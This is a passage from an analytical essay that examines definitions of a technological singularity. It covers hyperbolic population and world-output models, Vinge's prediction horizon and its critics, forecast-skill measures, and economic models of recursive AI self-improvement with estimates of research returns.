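The date passed quietly. Von Foerster's home city held a "Doomsday Conference" to mark it, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that many of the researchers there laughed at the forecast. About 8.3 billion people were alive at the time, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Berliner Zeitung reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

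Birchenall argues that the mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster mistook the conditions of one period for a permanent law. He points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the growth of the Neolithic, when farming spread, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. In newer fits, too, the hyperbola describes one stretch of history. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, uses estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that the population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years, then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending that last stretch gives an infinite population in 2030. A careful fit with sixty more years of data can therefore still produce a date close to von Foerster's, decades after the growth rate began to fall, which is a good reason to distrust dates from this method.

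### World output and the date 2047

If people have turned the gains from technology into income since the 1960s, population is no longer the right measure. Total output, which is population times output per person, might have stayed on a hyperbolic path after population left it.

David Roodman tested this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His growth rule resembles the one above, but includes chance. Chance events such as plagues and inventions have lasting effects in his model, because a lucky century leaves the economy larger and a larger economy grows faster. In a fixed formula, they are only temporary deviations from a smooth curve. His model therefore gives a range of possible futures instead of a single path. He estimated from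 the data how strongly growth depends on size, without assuming that the dependence was positive, and found it was well above zero. In the median projection, world output becomes infinite in 2047.

Roodman took the infinity to mean that, if the long pattern of history continued, another economic explosion was likely, and that it would be large but finite. He thought AI was its most plausible cause. He also thought the result showed that the human economy is unstable over long periods, so output might soar or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, output collapsed in some versions of his model.

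There are two reasons to be cautious about the date. First, nobody recorded the output of the ancient world. Researchers estimate it largely by multiplying the population by a guess at income per head, which they assume stayed near subsistence for thousands of years. Most of the output series is therefore the population series in different units, so it adds little independent evidence for hyperbolic growth. Second, growth has slowed in recent decades, for which the data are best. The world economy grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by 3 to 4 percent in most years since, though it is several times larger now. Roodman acknowledged that recent growth had been slower than his model predicted. The shape of the curve is also in dispute. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg surveys, found that a few separate exponential eras fit the history of world output better than a hyperbola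 does.

The slowdown doesn't rule out a later acceleration. In a model that includes chance, half a century of disappointing growth is unlucky but possible. But the slowdown does make steady hyperbolic growth less probable than it looked in 1970, for the same reason that people should have doubted the population formula in 1987.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

The demographic explanation for the failure also suggests how the feedback could start again. People choose how many children to have, and children take two decades to grow up, whereas factories can build machines as fast as investment allows. If machines could do all the work that people do, a richer economy could once more produce a larger workforce.

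Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a type I explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit but is finite at every date. Only a type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, is a singularity under this definition.

Their example of type I is an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, while human researchers keep improving technology at a constant percentage rate. Output is the number of machines multiplied by the level of technology. If owners reinvest a fixed share of output, the number of machines grows at a percentage rate that rises with technology. Suppose the number of machines initially grows at 3 percent a year and technology improves at 2 percent a year, so output initially grows at about 5 percent a year.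 If machines never wear out, output grows at about 8 percent a year after 35 years, 14 percent after 69 years and 24 percent after a century. The world economy has never grown at close to 24 percent a year, but output and its growth rate in this example remain finite at every date.

A type II explosion can follow if machines also do the research. A larger stock of machines then improves technology faster, and better technology makes the machines multiply faster. The three economists did not predict either outcome, and they pointed out that a few essential tasks that resist automation could hold back the whole economy, however productive the rest became.

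A very small change in the assumptions can separate the two types. Sandberg gives two examples from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In both, the growth rate depends on the logarithm of x, which rises so slowly that it only doubles when x goes from a thousand to a million. If the growth rate is 1 + log x, the result is a type I explosion, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. If the growth rate is 1 + (log x)², x becomes infinite after about 1.57 units of time. No historical statistics are accurate enough to tell these two rules apart. Data might show that growth is speeding up, but whether the curve reaches infinity depends mostly on which equation the modeller chose.

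Kurzweil's forecast is often misunderstood. It is a type I forecast, so showing that infinity is impossible does not refute it. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, he tentatively ruled out anything faster than an exponentially increasing growth rate because he thought infinite information was unlikely.

### Whether the infinity is a good objection

The computer scientist Ed Felten argues against a literal singularity in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, saying he knows of no theoretical reason to expect the rate of improvement in machine intelligence to become infinite. He writes that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity.

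Type I explosions support his last point. His claim that such growth almost never happens is weaker, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed it in a comment below the post. Christiano wrote that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. The population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, later at 0.01 percent, then at 0.1 percent, and eventually at 1 percent. At those rates it would double in about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 69 years. This approximate history shows that growth rates can rise a long way, though not that growth followed a single smooth curve.

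Critics often make a simpler objection, that nothing physical can be infinite, and they are right. Sandberg cites a physical limit on how much information matter can hold, about 10^43 bits for an object with a radius of one metre and a mass of one kilogram. The speed of light imposes another limit, because the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. But this second limit rules out permanent exponential growth too, and people still describe an economy as growing at 3 percent a year even though it can't do so for ever.

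Sandberg answers that an infinity in a formula marks where the formula stops applying. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain infinities, and physicists rely on both theories away from those points. Von Foerster's formula also fails in the distant past. According to his paper, it puts the human population at one about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, but nobody thinks this spoils its fit to the eighteenth century. Some economists instead require any plausible model of knowledge to stay finite at every future date and above zero at every past one. Under the growth rule used here, only exponential growth meets that requirement. Sandberg sees no reason to demand that such a simplified model hold for all time.

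The reply defends the models but removes most of the definition's content. If the infinity only means that something must change before a certain date, we can't learn from the formula what will change. The economy might settle into slower growth, run short of resources and collapse, or move to some new kind of growth. Sandberg describes models of cities that lead to each of these. Something always changes, because a physical quantity has to leave the curve before it becomes infinite. Population left its curve in about 1970, when people began to have smaller families. That would be a singularity if the end of any hyperbolic trend counted as one, but almost nobody would call it that.

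To be usable, the definition must therefore say how fast growth has to become before the formula fails. Christiano accepts that growth rates can't rise indefinitely, but asks whether they could still reach 10 percent a year, or 100 percent, which he thinks most people would count as a singularity. Population growth reached only about 2 percent before it began to fall. World output has never sustained growth of 10 percent a year, and at 100 percent it would double in a year or less.

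Under the weakened definition, a singularity is under way if the percentage growth rate of some broad quantity, such as world output, keeps rising through several doublings, and each doubling takes less time than the last. A single fast year would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because recoveries from recessions also produce such years. Three successive doublings of world output, in twenty years, then ten, then five, would be very strong evidence against steady exponential growth, but they would not show whether the explosion was of type I or type II.

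The iPhone meets neither version of the definition. The percentage growth rate of American smartphone ownership fell as the phones spread, and smartphones did not set off accelerating growth in the wider economy.

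## A singularity as the point where prediction fails

Under one definition, which Sandberg lists as the prediction horizon, a singularity is the point beyond which people can no longer foresee what will happen. Vinge wanted the word to convey, in part, "the idea of a place where a smooth simple model fails". He never meant that anything would become infinite, and in 1998 he called that implication probably the word's greatest weakness.

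### Vinge's argument

The argument starts with how people predict one another. To guess how a rival will respond to a price cut, a shopkeeper imagines being the rival, which works because their minds are alike. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that this ability to run "what if" simulations in the head lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tests each solution on living animals.

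To simulate a mind, a person must be able to have its ideas. Anyone who could foresee every invention of a mind greater than their own would already have made those inventions. Once greater minds do most of the inventing and their inventions shape the world, people can no longer rely on simulating minds, their main method of prediction. Vinge concluded that our old models would then be useless.

He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. Those who tried to work out in detail what technology might do felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after superhuman minds had appeared. This is evidence that novelists had trouble imagining the future, which is not quite the same as evidence that nobody could predict it.

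The argument also depends on how the greater mind differs from ours. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. We couldn't keep up with it, but we would recognise its motives and way of reasoning. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in quality, and only this kind would put a mind's ideas completely out of our reach. To illustrate it, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

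Even then, we may still be able to foresee what will happen. In chess, the standard example, nobody can predict the best program's next move without playing as well as it does, but almost anyone can predict that it will beat them. If we know what a mind is trying to do and how able it is, we can often predict the result without knowing the method. Vinge himself made a sweeping prediction about the period he called unknowable when he suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. The argument that prediction fails is much stronger if we don't know what the greater minds want.

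### Unpredictable, incomprehensible or irreversible

Writers often conflate Vinge's claim with two others, that people from before the change could not understand the world after it and that the change is irreversible. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) reported that believers think of the singularity as an irreversible shift, then argued that nobody could put a date on it when experts were "confounded about where we'll be next month". Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* interprets the two men as suggesting that we have passed a point of no return on the path to AGI.

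The black-hole metaphor adds to the confusion. *Is This the Singularity?* explains that in physics, a singularity is a place where the equations for gravity stop making sense, much as division by zero does. Close to it, gravity is so strong that light can't escape, and the boundary of that region is called the event horizon. A black hole therefore combines a point where theory breaks down with a boundary that nobody outside can see past and nobody who crosses can return from.

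A change can be unpredictable, incomprehensible or irreversible without being all three. Hardly anyone predicted that the Berlin Wall would open in November 1989, but everybody understood the news. The extinction of the dodo is irreversible but easy to understand. Airline passengers who know nothing about aerodynamics can predict fairly well when they will land. Evidence that a change is hard to predict is therefore not evidence that people from the past couldn't understand it, or that we couldn't undo it.

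### Explaining the iPhone to someone from 1908

Newitz proposed a test of incomprehensibility in a 2008 column, just after Apple announced its second iPhone model, the iPhone 3G. Under this test, a technology is not revolutionary if one could explain it in a few sentences to people who lived a hundred years ago.

The column's example is a woman in San Francisco in 1908. She is told that the Kindle, Amazon's electronic reader, is a mechanical instrument that lets her read every book in her library by pressing levers, and that the iPhone is a "combination phonograph and telephone" that fits in her sleeve. The iPhone's size startles her, but she has seen phonographs and used telephones, so she slides it up her sleeve and calls a friend while out shopping. The internet is harder to explain to her. Comparing it to a giant repository of newspapers, shops, notes scribbled on walls or phone calls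 doesn't quite describe it, and neither does combining them all. Newitz doesn't think connecting to the internet makes the iPhone a singularity, because adding a new technology to old ones is only an upgrade, like electrifying a machine that used to run on steam.

The result depends heavily on who writes the description. "Phonograph and telephone" leaves out the web pages and the maps. The iPhone 3G also had satellite positioning, which Newitz lists among the technologies that would be hard to explain. A similarly generous description would make the internet understandable to the woman too. It could be called a telegraph in every home, on which anyone can send a letter or a photograph, or call up a page from a distant library, for almost nothing. She would miss a great deal about the internet, but just as much about the phone. It is usually harder to explain what people will do with a machine,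 such as change what they mean by friendship, than what the machine does.

The test also gives odd results in the most important cases. It would class nuclear weapons as ordinary, because "one bomb that destroys a city" is a short sentence and H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic bombs in 1914. It would also class a superintelligence as ordinary, although Vinge considered such a mind the essence of the singularity. "A machine that is cleverer than any person at everything" would astonish the woman in San Francisco, but she would understand it.

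Another weakness is that the test only works in hindsight, since someone must already have the technology to describe it to people from the past. The answer also depends on how far back we go. Few products on sale in 2008 would have baffled anyone from 1998. Newitz says that aeroplanes would be a singularity technology for people from the 1700s, though even that is doubtful, since a Montgolfier balloon carried two men over Paris in 1783. But if aeroplanes count, radio and X-rays presumably do too, and there have been dozens of singularities. The word would then describe the length of time between two dates, and any society that keeps inventing for long enough would pass through one singularity after another.

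### The 1998 discussion

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claim. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. A two-week debate followed in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. A published selection (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains 15 of the posts.

Vinge had compared humans trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans can, and so should be able to follow a general account of a more capable mind, if perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the years he had come to find a more moderate view plausible. On that view, the conscious part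 of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but draw on an enormous unconscious apparatus. Such a mind might seem to us like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

Hal Finney, a programmer, challenged the analogy by pointing out that animals can predict some things about people. Butterflies avoid large creatures, including people, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around us for millennia. Insects understand nothing of human society, but their instincts amount to a model of the world that is accurate on the few facts about us that matter to them. Finney thought humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour. This offers limited comfort, because the cockroach's instincts worked well until people invented insecticide, which those instincts could not have predicted.

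Others objected that prediction is not all or nothing. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a forecast is useful whenever it identifies some outcomes as more probable than others, and that physics already rules some out, such as signals that travel faster than light. Vinge conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhumans could not attain. Bostrom argued that, unless they make a serious mistake, the people who build a superintelligence should be able to influence its values, which would tell us a good deal about the world it would make. He also thought the claim that prediction fails discouraged planning, because people who can know nothing about the world after the singularity have no reason to steer towards a good one.

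Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke admirers who used the word "unknowable" to shut down speculation about superhumans. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came gradually.

By then Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence might plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found this milder wording hard to object to and turned to the question of timing. Nine days later he gave up trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's concept, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. The complaint is fair, because "less understandable" is a matter of degree and Vinge gave no threshold. Damien Sullivan, another participant,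 wrote that the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments went, since companies already make products, such as the Boeing 747, that no single person fully understands.

Michael Lorrey argued instead that no one would ever reach the singularity, which he regarded as the horizon of each person's view of the future. As people grow more intelligent they see further, so the horizon retreats and they still think of themselves as ordinary humans. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see it that way. He still used the term "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he doubted that the same person would exist afterward. It would be strange to describe an embryo's development into a child as the embryo's horizon moving back.

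Lorrey's argument works only for people whose abilities grow along with the technology. If machines improve but people don't, the horizon beyond which people can't predict moves closer. It recedes only if our means of forecasting improve as fast as the world becomes harder to forecast, and we can measure whether they do.

### Whether anyone inside would notice

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the black hole comparison when he told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when we have crossed into the singularity, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Someone falling into a black hole will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, but everything will still seem the same as before.

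If crossing the event horizon feels like nothing, a normal-seeming day is about as probable after the crossing as before it, so it is almost no evidence of which side we are on. In June 2025, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and that the experience was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be (Fortune, 2025). In the same post he forecast that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. Someone who believed that prediction had already failed would be unlikely to publish a forecast for the following year, so the claim makes more sense if he meant that there was no way back.

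Such a claim can be checked for a black hole. A traveller who feels nothing at the event horizon can still calculate when they cross it, because the horizon of a non-rotating black hole lies about three kilometres from the centre for every solar mass the hole contains. Technology has no such formula, so we have to ask what people could still undo. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom The Week also quotes, says we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that greed is the main reason we don't. He is probably right that it is physically possible, but a step that nobody is willing to reverse may be irreversible in practice.

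A failure of prediction is different, because people living through it would notice their forecasts going wrong.

### Measuring the horizon

To find out how far ahead people can see, we can collect forecasts that they made a month, a year and five years in advance and score each group separately. For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. We then compare the forecasters with a simple rule that uses no expertise, such as giving every event the frequency with which similar events happened in the past:

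skill = 1 − (forecasters' score ÷ simple rule's score)

If the forecasters score 0.15 and the rule scores 0.20, skill is 0.25. A skill of zero means the forecasters do no better than the rule. Skill normally falls as the range lengthens, and the forecasting horizon is the range at which it reaches zero. Under this version of the definition, a singularity is approaching if the horizon keeps shrinking, for example from five years to one year and then to a month.

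The original length of the prediction horizon matters because in some fields it was always short. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found, well before chatbots were in common use, that experts' political forecasts declined towards chance about five years out. Not knowing how AI will affect politics by 2040 is therefore not a sign of a singularity. The horizon can also move outwards, as Lorrey described. Weather forecasters have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade, thanks largely to satellites and faster computers.

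A large error does not by itself show that something is unpredictable. Suppose a quantity takes the values 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years. One forecaster predicts 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another predicts 1, 8, 16 and 8. Both are wrong by a factor of two every time. But doubling the first forecaster's answers makes all of them correct, and no such adjustment rescues the second. Statisticians separate the two parts of the error:

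average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Measured in doublings, the first forecaster's errors are all −1, and the second's are −1, +1, +1 and −1. The average squared error is the square of the average error, or bias, plus the variance of the errors. That is 1 + 0 for the first forecaster and 0 + 1 for the second. A forecaster who knows about a bias can correct for it, so only the variance measures unpredictability.

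### How forecasts of AI have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In its 2022 tournament, it asked how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

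A newer forecast may have failed in the same way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the one on the equations of fluid flow. If the 60 percent was spread evenly over the period, the chance of success within the first ten months was about 3 percent. A proof that holds up would be a surprise, though the forecast didn't rule out an early success.

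The panel has also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure here is the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI model completes with 80 percent success. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these median forecasts:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 (1.5 hours at the time of the survey) | Year it reaches 8 hours |
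|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Together, the experts' two answers assume a sharp slowdown. They expected the horizon to grow by a factor of about 2.3 in the rest of 2026, and then to take until about 2030 to grow by roughly the same factor again. That may be right, but in another 2026 report on its panel, the institute judged that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

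Underestimates of this kind look more like bias than unpredictability, because shifting the experts' forecasts towards faster progress would have made them more accurate. But benchmark scores tend to rise together, so several underestimates may reflect a single mistake, and a correction that worked for three years could fail in the fourth. The forecasts also varied widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A result that surprises the median expert may therefore not surprise those who expected faster progress.

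Forecasting errors haven't all led to revisions in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) reports that forecasters moved their dates for AGI later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. It adds that rational forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since if they could, they should make it now. AI Futures, a research group on the faster side of the debate, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts had become only slightly earlier and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. One would expect forecasters to become less confident if they were losing the ability to predict the future, though greater confidence doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate.

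Experts would probably underestimate AI progress both if it were fast but fairly regular and if prediction were breaking down, so their underestimates do little to show which is happening. Stronger evidence for a singularity would be forecasts that stay scattered even after correcting for bias, with the wide scatter appearing in shorter-range forecasts each year.

If AI becomes a better forecaster than people are, it might also let those who rely on it see further into the future, even if they can't follow its reasoning. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published superforecasters' estimates of when AI would beat them on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary differed greatly from the full report. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, favours combining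 them with AI.

The iPhone was not a singularity in Vinge's sense, because ordinary human minds designed it and there is no sign that it reduced how far ahead people could forecast. It did prove some forecasters wrong, including Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that it had no chance of gaining a significant market share. Under Newitz's test, the answer depends on whether the person describing the phone mentions the internet.

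## A singularity as machines improving machine intelligence

Good's intelligence explosion concerns where smarter minds would come from, whereas Vinge's claim about the unknowable concerns what people can foresee. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. This becomes an intelligence explosion only if each round of gains makes the next one come faster.

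### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

Good's argument from the mid-1960s has two premises and two steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

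Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Step 3 follows from the premises, but step 4 needs a further assumption. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can build. Since it designs better than they do, it can design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same. But the argument doesn't establish how large the improvements are. If the first improvement is 10 percent, the second 5 percent, and each later one half the one before, every machine is more intelligent than its designer, yet none is as much as 22 percent more intelligent than the first machine.

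In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers took as premises that there will be human-level artificial intelligence (AI), that it will lead to systems more intelligent than any person (AI+), and that those will lead to systems at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse (AI++). He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, provided that no disaster or deliberate decision prevented them.

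He defended the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers could in principle emulate. For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as programming, rather than one like human reproduction, which they can't easily push beyond the human level. The third relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, fewer than fifty generations raise intelligence a hundredfold.

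Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. Thorstad denies it, objecting that Chalmers supports it with only one comparison, between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designed nothing important. The comparison comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are fair, but they show only that Chalmers hasn't supported the thesis, not that it is false.

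The same argument explains why, without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected only technical riches. However much people invent, the minds that make and find uses for inventions stay the same. Technical riches can provide more laboratories and better instruments, but human ability still limits the pace of progress. That limit rises only when people create something better at inventing than they are. Vinge, whom Live Science quotes, expected the resulting "intellectual runaway" to be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

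### The condition for an explosion

Economists who study research have a formula that can replace the proportionality thesis with something measurable. Let A be the capability of AI and R the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research effort helps. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes A grow only about 52 percent faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each time A doubles, its growth rate with a fixed number of researchers falls by about 29 percent.

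While people do the research, R depends on budgets and on how many people companies can hire. If AI does all of it, R grows with A. Software that is twice as efficient, for example, lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. With A in place of R, the formula becomes

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same condition for fully automated research with constant computing power. When growth is steady, A doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, doubling the effort produces more than one doubling of capability, which then more than doubles the effort.

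With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 10 percent. The table shows how these small differences accumulate over successive doublings if the first takes a year.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | +7% | none | −10% |
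| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | 2 times | the same | 0.35 times |
| Years until A is about 1,000 times larger | 7.5 | 10 | 17 |
| Years until A is about a million times larger | 11 | 20 | 64 |
| Years until the formula gives infinity | 15 | never | never |

The value of r determines whether progress keeps speeding up after full automation, but even with a low r, an enormous burst of progress could come before growth slows. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a single leading AI company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI matched their ability at today's running costs. Such companies employ thousands. With λ = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research effort would make A grow 63 times faster. Even with r = 0.8, A would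 then have to double about 40 times before growth fell back to its old rate, if nothing else slowed it.

The formula also assumes that each improvement feeds back immediately. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead considers the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. If each generation takes three months, only a finite number can fit into any period, so A can't become infinite on a particular date, however large the gains are. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord also points out that models of this kind usually measure efficiency, so they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of automated researchers soars, rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats the result as a sort of lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

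### Estimates of r

Fully automated AI research doesn't exist yet, so estimates of r have to come from years when people did the work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges are wide. Two of the three extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Davidson and Houlden estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

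The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting the different authors who had published papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Existing estimates measure progress by how much less computation it takes to train a system to a given standard, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how much computation it takes to run a trained system. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates.

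The supply of computing power also grew quickly in the years that the data cover, which probably makes the estimates too high. Some ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help mainly on large computers, so researchers may be getting credit for gains that would have been much smaller without the additional machines. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of such ideas, and that most software progress might be due to better training data rather than new algorithms. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true r could be higher. Overall, the estimates slightly favour an r above 1 but are far from establishing it.

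Chan and colleagues calculate that if the estimates were right and no other obstacle appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that researchers duplicate each other's work. If we keep the same ratio but set λ to 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

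### Three feedback loops

AI can also help improve itself through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops, each with its own delay. The research group gives the following estimates, which it calls very rough.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Possible improvement before physical limits |
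|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and other programs | Months to train a new system | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000 times, with energy captured on Earth |

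Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent if the software and chip technology loops run together, and at 90 percent if all three loops do. These estimates assume that AI has taken over all the work in the loops, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

The slower loops have better odds because their returns are more reliable. In the past, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. In chip production, twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials last. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate.

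AI companies would probably automate software work first, because it happens on their own computers and is easier to automate than a mine or a factory. If software progress failed to accelerate after that work was fully automated, that would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by software alone, but much weaker evidence against one that began decades later with robots building chip factories.

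### Whether the loops are strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In their models, a machine that can do all AI research need not set off an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find or another input may run short. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay constant. This can begin before AI does all the research, if better AI adds enough to the research effort.

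They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI tests. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a system's score by about 4.5 points. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is roughly 15 percent more effort for each point.

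The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain works out to only about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

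They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough, though they appear to be getting stronger. This conclusion is more secure for the whole period since early 2025 than for the last few months, because 9 percent is an average and the most recent points may have been worth more than the first ones. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 8 percent, just below the observed figure, if the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

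An acceleration could also be narrow. AI may improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, including a good deal of AI research, but slowly at other work. Algorithms would then advance faster and faster without a similar change in the economy.

This self-improvement could also be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and cite several researchers who think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A few quick improvements are therefore much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than gains that continue after the easy ones have run out.

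### Thorstad's objections

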